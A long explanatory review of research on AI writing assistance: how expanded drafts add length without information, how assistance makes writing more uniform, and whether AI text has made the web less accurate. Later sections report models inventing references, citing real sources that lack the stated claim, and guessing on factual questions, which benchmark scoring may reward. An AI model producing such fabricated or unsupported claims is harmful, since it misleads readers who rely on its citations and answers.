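Suppose a parent wants a crossing outside a school and types five bullet points into a chatbot:

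- Mill Road, by the primary school
- two children hit since March
- nearest crossing 400 metres away
- council said no in 2024, too expensive
- we want a zebra crossing

The chatbot turns these notes into a 500-word essay that opens with the importance of keeping children safe, explains how crossings slow traffic, and urges the council to put lives before budgets. The essay reads well, but all its information about Mill Road was already in the 28 words of notes. It takes two minutes to read, compared with about seven seconds for the notes.

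The general rule is the data-processing inequality. Call what the author knows about the case *K*, the notes *N* and the finished text *T*. If the model has no source on the case except the notes, then

*I*(*K*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*K*; *N*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that the text cannot contain more information about the author's own knowledge than the notes did, however good the model is.

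When a model expands a parent's note into an essay, the essay can easily give readers less information than the note. Suppose the note reports two accidents on Mill Road, and a reader thinks any of eight roads is equally likely to be the dangerous one. The name "Mill Road" gives the reader log₂ 8, or 3 bits of information. If the essay says only "a busy road near a local school", and that description fits four of the eight, the reader gets 1 bit. Invented details also destroy information. If the model adds that "parents have complained for years", a reader can't tell whether the parent knew this or the model made it up, and then has reason to doubt the two accidents as well.

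*There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* (Alpert, 2026), a policy for engineers at the company Clay, reaches much the same conclusion without the mathematics. Alpert argues that every rewrite changes the meaning, and that information is lost when the rewriter doesn't know exactly what the author had in mind. She advises anyone who wants to turn a short prompt into a long document to consider sharing the prompt. Otherwise, as *The AI Heat Pump* (2025) describes, one person may have AI expand some bullet points and a busy colleague may have AI condense the result. By the same inequality, the colleague's summary can't contain more of the sender's knowledge than the original bullets did.

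The inequality limits only what the text reveals about the author's own knowledge, which weakens it as an argument against AI assistance. A model can also add facts learned in training, such as how a driver's speed affects a child's chance of survival or how residents can apply for a crossing. If they are true, these facts inform readers who didn't know them. The author can also raise the limit by supplying more information. If the chatbot asks what time the accidents happened and the parent answers, the essay can include a fact that wasn't in the notes.

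The mathematics also assumes an ideal reader who extracts everything the notes contain, which real readers don't do. A neighbour understands "council said no in 2024" at once, but a stranger may need to be told which council and what it refused. A few connecting sentences can therefore help people understand more, even though they add no information in the technical sense. This is a good reason to turn notes into paragraphs, but it rarely justifies 500 words.

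### Which writers produce better text with help

The best recent evidence that AI assistance can improve a text without lengthening it comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The researchers gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Graders who did not know which students had access scored the essays, and the researchers averaged these scores with a language model's.

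Essays by students with access to AI assistance scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for organisation and 0.29 for style and clarity. A gain of that size would move a student in the middle of the class ahead of roughly another tenth of their classmates. The improvements in use of evidence and relevance were smaller and could be due to chance. Length and readability did not change significantly, although an experiment of this size could have missed a modest increase in length.

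This does not contradict the Change.org result, because the tasks were different. The students had a target of 500 words, which left little room for padding, whereas a petition can be any length. The model could also supply plenty of information about carbon capture, but none about the petitioner's street. When the subject is public knowledge, a model can improve both the content and the prose.

The gain in quality came mainly from students who let AI do some of the writing. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to group the students who used ChatGPT. The seven who had it do the work for them scored 1.5 standard deviations above the students without access, and the 20 who mixed this with asking for explanations scored 0.89 above. The 46 who used it only for explanations and feedback scored 0.09 above. These groups are small and students chose their own approach, so the comparison is only suggestive.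 A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the seven no longer had an advantage.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) also reviews other trials, in which AI gave feedback on students' writing. In Zhang's trial with 259 university students, AI feedback affected organisation more than content. Meyer and colleagues found that feedback from an older OpenAI model helped 459 German secondary students revise their texts. These gains come with less risk of padding because the students still choose the wording.

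AI usually helps weaker writers most. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports this pattern across many experiments, including one by Noy and Zhang in which AI brought less skilled professionals roughly up to their colleagues' level. The review also finds that skilled writers who use AI as a "ghostwriter" risk becoming anchored to its draft and producing worse work than they would alone. Using it as a "sounding board" for comments did not make their work worse, and it still helped weaker writers. Change.org is a partial exception. Among people whose first petition had drawn no comments, those with the AI tool did no better with their second than those without it. However, this result measures support for the petition, and the text itself may well have improved.

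The amount of text a model suggests at a time also matters. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which suggesting whole paragraphs improved quality but suggesting single sentences did not. Writers who got paragraphs felt less ownership of the text and less satisfied with it, which is a problem if a good text also needs its author to check and cut it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers revising abstracts made far fewer changes to those written by AI, largely because the text already read smoothly. Writers may therefore leave unnecessary sentences in a fluent draft that they might have noticed while fixing a clumsy one.

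## Does AI assistance make writing more alike?

In controlled experiments, people who write with a language model produce more similar texts than people who write alone. The effect is usually small, and the evidence is stronger for wording than for ideas. There is weaker evidence that writing across whole websites has become more alike since ChatGPT's release, because the usual measure of similarity also depends on text length. One such claim, about Reddit, failed in November 2026 when its author corrected for length.

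The worry goes back to an experiment that Doshi and Hauser published in 2024. As *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises it, writers who could see a model's ideas wrote better stories, but their stories were more alike.

### Words, sentences and ideas

Texts can be alike in their words, their sentence structure or their ideas. "Put a zebra crossing on Mill Road" and "Put a speed camera on Mill Road" share most of their words and the same structure, but they ask for different things. "Mill Road needs a zebra crossing" makes the same request as the first sentence but has a different structure.

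Similarity in wording is the easiest kind to measure, by counting the words and phrases that two texts share. To compare sentence structure, software can turn each sentence into a tree that shows which words depend on which. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) applied this method to scientific abstracts from four fields. In all four, the trees became shallower relative to the earlier trend, and their depth varied less. Lists of three items also became more common in abstracts on AI and statistics. This is only indirect evidence that authors now write more alike, because sentences can become more uniform within each abstract while authors differ from one another as much as before.

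To compare ideas, researchers either label the main idea of each text or use embeddings, the lists of numbers representing meaning with which Corpus and colleagues compared petitions. One can picture each list as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When every arrow has length 1, the cosine is simply the sum of the products of matching numbers, written *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ. For *n* texts, the mean pairwise cosine similarity is

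*H* = (sum of *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ over all *i* ≠ *j*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose petition A asks for a crossing, petition B asks for a crossing and a speed camera, and petition C asks only for a camera. Their embeddings are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The similarity is 0.8 for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, and 0 for A and C, so the average is 0.47. If C's author then lets a model add a passage about crossings, C's embedding might change to (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity to B would rise to 0.96 and its similarity to A to 0.6, which would raise the average to 0.79.

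A similarity score means little by itself because it depends on the embedding model and the task. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026), random pairs of Reddit comments average 0.92 with one embedding model and 0.11 with another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Comparisons are informative only between groups that did the same task and were measured with the same embedding model.

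### Writing about Diwali with an American accent

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with the tab key. In this group, the suggestions supplied about 53% of the Indian participants' text and 42% of the Americans' text.

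The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Similarity also rose within each country, though by less. To see which group had moved more towards the other, the researchers compared AI users in one country with unaided writers in the other. Indians using AI wrote more like unaided Americans, by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans using AI wrote more like unaided Indians, by 0.12.

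The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the two countries' texts apart. Its accuracy was 90.6% on unaided texts and 83.5% on texts written with AI. On the emails, which don't mention dishes or festivals, accuracy fell from 83% without AI to 60% with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, so the classifier could barely tell the AI-assisted emails apart. This drop suggests that the AI changed people's style as well as their cultural references.

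One participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows, while another with AI wrote about lights, sweets and family gatherings. A participant without AI wrote about making biryani in the Malabar style with nutmeg, while one with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the change, so the examples don't show how often it happened. The choice of subject changed less. The model's first festival suggestion was always Christmas, but only 14% of Indians with AI wrote about it, compared with 12.5% of those without.

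Random assignment makes this good evidence that the suggestions caused the convergence. The size of the effect is less certain than the published margins of error imply, because the main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, although they come from only 118 people and each text appears in at least two dozen pairs. Unlike chatbot users, participants also could not tell the model what kind of suggestion they wanted.

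Heavier use of AI could remove more signs of a writer's background from the text. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that traces of writers' native languages became weaker when a model rewrote their scientific abstracts. The paper treats this result as an upper bound on the effect, because real authors don't all put their entire abstracts through the same model.

### Same style, different approach

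*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studies computer code because it is hard to separate what people say from how they say it in prose. Burtch analyzed 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to make the best predictions from the same data. He compared the literal code by counting words and word pairs, giving rarer ones more weight. He then used an embedding model designed to find programs that do the same job to compare the programs' approaches.

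The clearest convergence was in the choice of "random seed", a number programmers often set so that they can repeat a calculation that involves chance. Its value hardly matters, and many pick 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026. In Burtch's regression, the share rose by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and by about 1.2 points a month afterwards.

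The rest of the code also became more alike, mainly in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. Programmers' choices of machine-learning algorithm did not become more alike. Burtch attributes this to programmers telling the assistant which algorithm they want and leaving the rest to it, so that the rest converges on the model's defaults.

Average similarity rose significantly for literal code and not for approach, but the two estimates' margins of error overlap, so the contrast between style and approach is less certain than it looks. Effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a contest's programs differ, provides better evidence. For literal code, it started at about 33 and fell by 0.16 a month relative to its earlier trend, while for approach it did not change significantly. Kaggle also rewards people for finding an approach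 that nobody else has tried, an incentive that someone writing a petition or a product description doesn't have.

AI assistance does seem to make the ideas in essays slightly more alike. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people wrote one argumentative and one creative essay, and some got comments from a chatbot as they wrote. The researchers had a model extract three to five key points from each essay, then compared the points rather than the prose. The points' average similarity was 0.735 for people who wrote alone and 0.748 for those with one assistant, a statistically significant but tiny increase. The assistant only gave feedback, in messages of up to 50 words, so the ideas of people who ask for a whole draft may well converge more.

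### Why writers converge

AI assistance may make texts more alike even when people use different models, because the models often write similar things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from the same data, or from text that other models had written, but developers keep the training details secret.

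These scores overstate the problem, since answers with different ideas already score about 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold the original study emphasised. In that study, 61% of pairs of answers from a single model scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety, so some of the convergence is real. We don't know whether people would give more varied answers, because neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from online workers, but suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

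A model's training after it has learned from raw text makes its answers more uniform. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to favour answers that the model already considered likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A simple way to model the effect is to raise each answer's probability to a power and rescale:

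new probability of an answer = *p*^γ / (sum of *p*^γ over all answers), with γ > 1

Suppose a model gives a leak as the cause of a boiler's pressure loss 60% of the time, a faulty valve 30% and a flat expansion vessel 10%. With γ = 2, these shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. The least common answer becomes much rarer, although nobody judged it wrong.

Researchers agree that preference training reduces variety, but disagree about whether the step before it, in which a model learns from example answers, does too. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a study in which both steps reduced variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites another in which only preference training did. Even so, the examples can introduce clichés. Hamilton and Mimno, also cited in the second paper, traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and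 a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

Shared instructions add to the effect. Change.org's tool used the same hidden prompt for everybody, which probably helped make petitions more alike. Similarly, people who type only "write a petition about road safety" into a chatbot all get its defaults. *Default Lock-In* argues that the Western slant of these defaults has an economic cause, the unequal distribution of computing power, and that more varied training data would address the slant but not its cause.

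### When similarity measures length

In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. The study used six million comments from two political forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, and the result held up under several statistical methods. Liu withdrew the finding that November in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

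Right-leaning users' comments in r/AskConservatives shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Their measured similarity fell as they got shorter, which looked like growing diversity, and stopped falling when their length did. In the statistical model, this change in trend appeared as an effect of ChatGPT.

Length matters because the study's embedding of a comment was an average over its words. Each word contributes something common to all text and something particular to itself. In a long comment, the particular parts largely cancel out. If the words of two comments are otherwise unrelated, then roughly

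similarity = 1 / (1 + *v*/*k*)

where *k* is the number of words in each comment and *v* is how large the particular part is relative to the common part. With *v* = 10, two unrelated comments of 10 words score 0.50, and two of 100 words score 0.91. Real embedding models are more complicated, and for some of them similarity barely changes with length, or even falls.

Liu and Shu checked this by cutting 20,000 long comments to different lengths. The comments' average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 words, a difference eight times as large as the effect Liu first reported. They then replaced every comment in the study with a random one of about the same length, so that only the lengths were preserved. The random comments still reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and progressives.

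In the corrected analysis, Liu used a better embedding model and compared only comments of similar length. The change among right-leaning users of r/AskConservatives fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.48). The difference between the two camps also almost vanished, but the test could have detected only a very large difference, so AI may still have had a smaller effect on these forums. The two camps' comments did move closer to each other between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

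The same problem can arise when texts get longer. Answers on two technical Stack Exchange sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, appeared to become more alike after ChatGPT was released. Liu and Shu found that the answers had grown longer, and that length accounted for the whole effect.

Other findings may need rechecking. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure similarity and judged ten to be at medium or higher risk. These were six of the twelve studies that compared different periods, but only four of the nineteen that compared groups at one time. The Change.org result is among the ten because the tool also made petitions much longer. The finding may still hold, since its embeddings came from a different kind of model, but checking it would require comparing petitions of equal length. The experiment with Indian and American writers is at less risk because the texts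 in all four groups were of similar length.

Liu and Shu remeasured the similarity of Doshi and Hauser's 293 stories with three embedding models. With each model, the stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were again more similar to each other. However, a popular correction reversed the result. It subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescales the remainder to length 1. The AI-assisted stories were close to the average, so subtracting it left mostly noise, which the rescaling magnified. Burtch used this correction for average similarity but not for effective rank, which is another reason to give effective rank more weight.

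### The tenth article on a subject

Someone who reads several articles on a subject learns less from each new one, because some of its points are already familiar. Convergence makes this happen faster. Suppose there are 20 useful things to know about buying a used car, and each article covers five of them at random. The expected number of new points in the *n*th article is

5 × (1 − 5/20)^(*n* − 1)

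The second article adds 3.75 new points and the tenth adds 0.38. After ten articles, the reader has seen about 19 of the 20 points. If every writer uses a model that picks from the same eight points, the second article adds 1.9 new points and the tenth adds almost none. The reader never learns the other 12, even though each article is as informative as before when read alone.

Agreement between articles also becomes less useful as evidence. Ten articles that recommend the same gearbox check look like ten independent opinions, but they may all repeat one model's answer, including its mistakes. Similar shared mistakes may occur in Kaggle contests. In contests where the programs were more alike, scores dropped further between the public ranking and the final one, which uses data that contestants haven't been scored on before. Burtch presents this as a correlation, and contests may differ in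 other ways that explain it.

Uniformity can still help readers when texts share a layout but differ in content. Someone comparing ten recipes benefits if each lists its ingredients first and gives the oven temperature in the same place. Conventional variable names probably make a stranger's code easier to follow too, although Burtch did not test this. The AI-assisted description of biryani did not help readers by leaving out details such as the Malabar style and the nutmeg, which would have fit in a standard recipe format.

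### Asking for something different

The simplest way to get more varied writing from a model is to ask for it. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five reworded ones. With the plain request, 80.5% of the answers about time compared it to a river. The most effective rewording told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Across all topics, it nearly tripled the answers' effective rank, a measure of how varied they were.

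The gain in ideas was smaller. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could be due to chance. The labelling model also left far more of the reworded answers unclassified, so the count is uncertain. Rewording a request clearly makes answers more varied as measured by an embedding model, but it may not give readers many more ideas.

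Another method, verbalized sampling, is to ask for several answers at once. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user requests, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This gives the less typical jokes a chance of being chosen, whereas a user who always takes the first would still get the obvious one.

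Using more than one model may also help. In the essay experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave some participants both Claude and ChatGPT, with separate roles. For the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. The similarity of ideas was 0.737, almost the same as for people writing alone, and the essays were about as good as those written with one assistant. Similarity with a single assistant was 0.748, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). The experiment also can't separate the effect of using two models from that of assigning two roles. The roles seem the more likely cause, because different models' answers overlap so much. Participants with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often.

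A writer can also give the model more specifics to work from. If a hundred parents ask only for a petition about road safety, they will get much the same petition, whichever chatbot they use. A parent who mentions the two accidents on Mill Road and the council's refusal will get a petition with details that the others lack.

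## Has AI-written text made the web less accurate?

Nobody yet knows whether AI-written text has made the web as a whole less accurate. The broadest study so far found no link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false statements, but it checked so few pages that it would probably have missed even a doubling of errors on AI-written ones. The evidence is much firmer for two narrower problems: references to works that don't exist, and claims attributed to real sources that don't contain them.

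### Six fears about AI text

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested six common fears on 33 monthly samples of English web pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with no more than one from each site. They ran the Pangram detector on each page's longest paragraph and skipped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. The AI share rose from almost nothing to about 35%.

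The researchers then correlated six features of the pages with the AI share across months. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that far from 0 if there were no relationship. The researchers also surveyed 853 American adults, about 300 for each fear.

| Fear | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Adults who agreed |
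|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | Average similarity between pages' embeddings | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
| More statements are false | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | 0.27 | Unclear |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages that software rates as positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
| Fewer articles link to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
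| Text gets longer but has less content | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |
| Everyone's style sounds the same | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |

Only similarity and positive tone rose significantly with the AI share. Six tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 26% chance of at least one false positive, but both results also pass a stricter threshold of 0.008 (0.05/6). In direct comparisons, AI pages were also 33% more similar to each other than human pages were, and they scored 0.70 for positive tone, compared with 0.34 for human pages. This doesn't prove that AI caused the more positive tone, since companies with something to sell write cheerfully anyway and may use AI more than others do. Differences in text length may also have affected the similarity result, as they did on Reddit.

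The other four measures showed no significant association, but some are poor tests of the fear in question. The link count includes links to other pages on the same site, so it doesn't measure how often writers cite outside sources. AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn do contain fewer links. Compression software detects repeated strings of characters, so it would catch a page that repeats a sentence, but not an essay that makes the same point five times in different words. Three-character sequences depend on the subject as well as the style, since two pages about plumbing will share "plu" and "umb".

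Most people surveyed held these fears, including ones that the tests did not support. The percentages for the accuracy question are unusable because the published shares who agreed, disagreed and were neutral add up to 110%. The question also asked whether people were personally encountering more false information and hallucinations, so their responses could reflect chatbot answers as well as web pages.

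### What the accuracy test could have missed

Dolezal and colleagues measured accuracy by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, pick out up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty people then looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence. The error rate was the share of claims they marked as refuted.

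Each person checked five pages. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* puts the total at only about 250 pages, or seven or eight for each month. With at most five claims a page, the error rate for a typical month is based on 38 claims or fewer.

An example shows why this matters. Suppose 5% of claims are false on human-written pages and 10% on AI-written ones. Then

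overall error rate = 5% + (AI share × 5 percentage points)

If human-written pages had an error rate of 5% and AI pages 10%, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75% as the AI share rose from 0 to 35%. But with only 38 claims a month, chance would typically move the monthly figure by 3.5 to 4 points, about twice the rise over three years. If the AI share grew steadily, a correlation test on 33 such months would find a significant link only about one time in nine. For an 80% chance of finding one, AI pages would need an error rate of about 30%, six times the human rate.

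The correlation of −0.19 therefore doesn't show that AI pages are as accurate as human ones. A similar correlation could easily occur if AI text had no effect on accuracy, improved it somewhat, or made it much worse. Comparing the AI pages directly with the human pages would have made better use of the same claims, with roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the doubling in this example. Dolezal and colleagues report such a comparison for similarity and tone, but not for accuracy.

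The test also counts a claim as an error only if someone can refute it. If a model invents a satisfied customer or a "thorough investigation" of a boiler, a fact-checker will find no evidence either way, so the claim won't count. The checkers spent an average of 41 minutes on their five pages, which is less than two minutes per claim for anyone who had the full 25 claims. According to The Decoder, Dolezal told 404 Media that AI could still be increasing the number of unverifiable claims.

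Another weakness is that the AI share rose between 2022 and 2025, so anything else that changed in those years could hide an effect on accuracy or create a false one. For example, if the archive had gradually saved more pages from careful publishers, their accuracy could have offset new errors elsewhere.

None of this means a large rise in errors is likely. Human-written pages contain mistakes too, and much AI text repeats widely known facts that models seldom get wrong. But the study does not settle whether AI-written text has made the web less accurate.

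### References to works that don't exist

Scholarly references are easier to check than most claims, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before journal publication, and PubMed Central, an archive of published medical and biological research.

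Some real works are missing from every database, and software misreads some titles. The researchers therefore used papers from before ChatGPT as a baseline:

invented share = share of titles not found now − share not found before ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues estimate the share of invented references from the rise in untraceable titles since 2021. If 1% of titles were untraceable then and 1.4% are today, the estimate is 0.4%. By August 2025, the estimated share had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that about 147,000 invented references entered the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December. Most of the growth came from papers with a few invented references among many real ones, and little came from papers that consist largely of fabrications.

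Maxim Topaz and colleagues also audited PubMed Central, in a study published in *The Lancet*, but found far fewer invented references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000. The rate for 2025 alone was higher, probably about one in 12,000, but still about a thirtieth of the estimate by Zhao and colleagues.

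The Lancet team's method undercounts invented references because it checked only references with an identifying number. That excluded more than a fifth of the total, and an invented reference may well have no number. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated how many of its findings were correct, but not how many invented references it missed. The other method overcounts because it treats any increase in untraceable titles as invention, whatever the cause. The true rate in medicine probably lies between the two estimates.

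The rise in invented references is more certain than their exact frequency, because each team used the same method throughout. In the Lancet audit, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

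AI is probably the main cause of invented references, although neither large audit can prove that it produced any particular one. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing, and in fields where such writing was more common. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because people had started using models to find sources as well as to polish prose. But the Lancet team also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers, as possible causes.

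Audits can also greatly exaggerate the problem. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported that 17% of references in 50 surveys of AI research were phantoms. After its author re-read the reference lists from the source files, the figure fell to about 0.14%. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 71 real references and 33 faulty ones. The tool that caught the most faulty references, 32 of the 33, also flagged 36 of the real ones. Without a baseline or a check by hand, such a tool would report many invented references in papers from any year.

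### Real sources that don't support the claim

A real reference can still mislead readers. Wiki Education, which trains university students and others to edit Wikipedia, examined this in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026). It ran the AI detector Pangram on 3,078 new articles that people in its programmes had written since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 as AI-written, and about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing them.

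Only 7% of the flagged articles had any fake sources, fewer than the staff expected. But more than two thirds had at least one sentence citing a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation had this fault.

These sentences may still be true. A model may generate a correct statement from its training data and then attach a source that sounds suitable. Fact-checkers like those in the web study, who could look for evidence anywhere, might have marked many such sentences as supported. But Wikipedia readers rely on the citation to check a claim, and if it doesn't support the claim, they have to search for evidence themselves.

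Wiki Education doesn't report how many human-written articles would fail the same review. Students misread sources and cite the wrong ones without AI, so some of these faults would have occurred anyway. But ordinary carelessness doesn't easily explain a failure in nearly every cited sentence. The articles date from 2025 or earlier, but in an update six months later, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education still names claims that don't match their sources as its central concern.

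### How often models guess

A model that lacks a fact can still produce a plausible sentence about it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, measures how often this happens on factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. The firm calculates

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The rate is thus the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the subject of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), had a rate of 59% in November 2026. The lowest rate was 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at particular settings for how long they reason. If two models each answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a 59% rate would give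 about 18 wrong answers, and the one with a 4% rate would give about one.

A model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often on the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers in the test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. Claude Fable 5.2's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or more than half of those it didn't get right. For LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, that rate was only 8%, although it presumably answered far fewer questions correctly.

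Part of the cause may be the way developers test their models. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models to attempt every question. Suppose a guess has a probability *p* of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one costs nothing, guessing earns *p* points on average, which is always better than the zero for a refusal. If a wrong answer costs a point, guessing earns

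*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

which is better than refusing only when *p* is above one half.

Guessing rates can fall quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% doesn't necessarily mean the problem got worse again, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

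### How errors get from the model to the page

Whether a wrong guess reaches readers depends on the author as well as the model. A rough estimate is

errors published = facts in the text × share the model doesn't know × hallucination rate × share of errors the author misses

Suppose an article contains 40 specific facts and the model hasn't learned 10% of them. The draft has 2.4 errors on average if the hallucination rate is 59%, and 0.16 if it is 4%. An author who catches three quarters of the errors in the first draft still publishes 0.6 errors per article, more than the 0.16 in the second draft with no checking. The estimate is crude because a model with freedom over what to include can leave out facts it hasn't learned, whereas a test requires a response to every question.

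Authors check references less than they think. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verified citations from AI, yet 42% pasted in references without checking. Among reviewers, who are supposed to catch such mistakes, 77% did not check references thoroughly.

The errors are also hard to notice. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue but none of the right authors. The people it names are all prominent in the field, so a hurried expert might well accept it. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references name real people, those people have published 69% more than people credited in comparable real references. Researchers who cite non-existent works tend to have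 published little, and may be less able to notice the error.

Later checks remove few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with untraceable references through to publication, and found that 85% of the invented references were still there. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the Lancet audit.

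Someone who looks up an invented reference may find it listed on Google Scholar and conclude that it's real. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if it has no copy of the work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for works that don't seem to exist.

### Where accuracy is most at risk

Zhao and colleagues argue that invented facts are probably more common in journalism, government reports and legal filings than in science, because those kinds of writing have no index for checking claims. This is plausible, but they inferred it from research papers and did not measure it directly. Research papers also contain dozens of references each, which models often get wrong from memory, while most web pages have few or none.

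The share of AI text in a field is a poor guide to the field's accuracy. Weather has the highest share of AI text among topics in American newspapers, but a forecast can be generated from a table of temperatures and wind speeds with little guesswork. An AI-written profile of a local councillor is riskier, because the model may have almost no information about that person and would have to fill the gaps with guesses. The same risk applies to product specifications, quotations, minor historical dates and the details of a court case.

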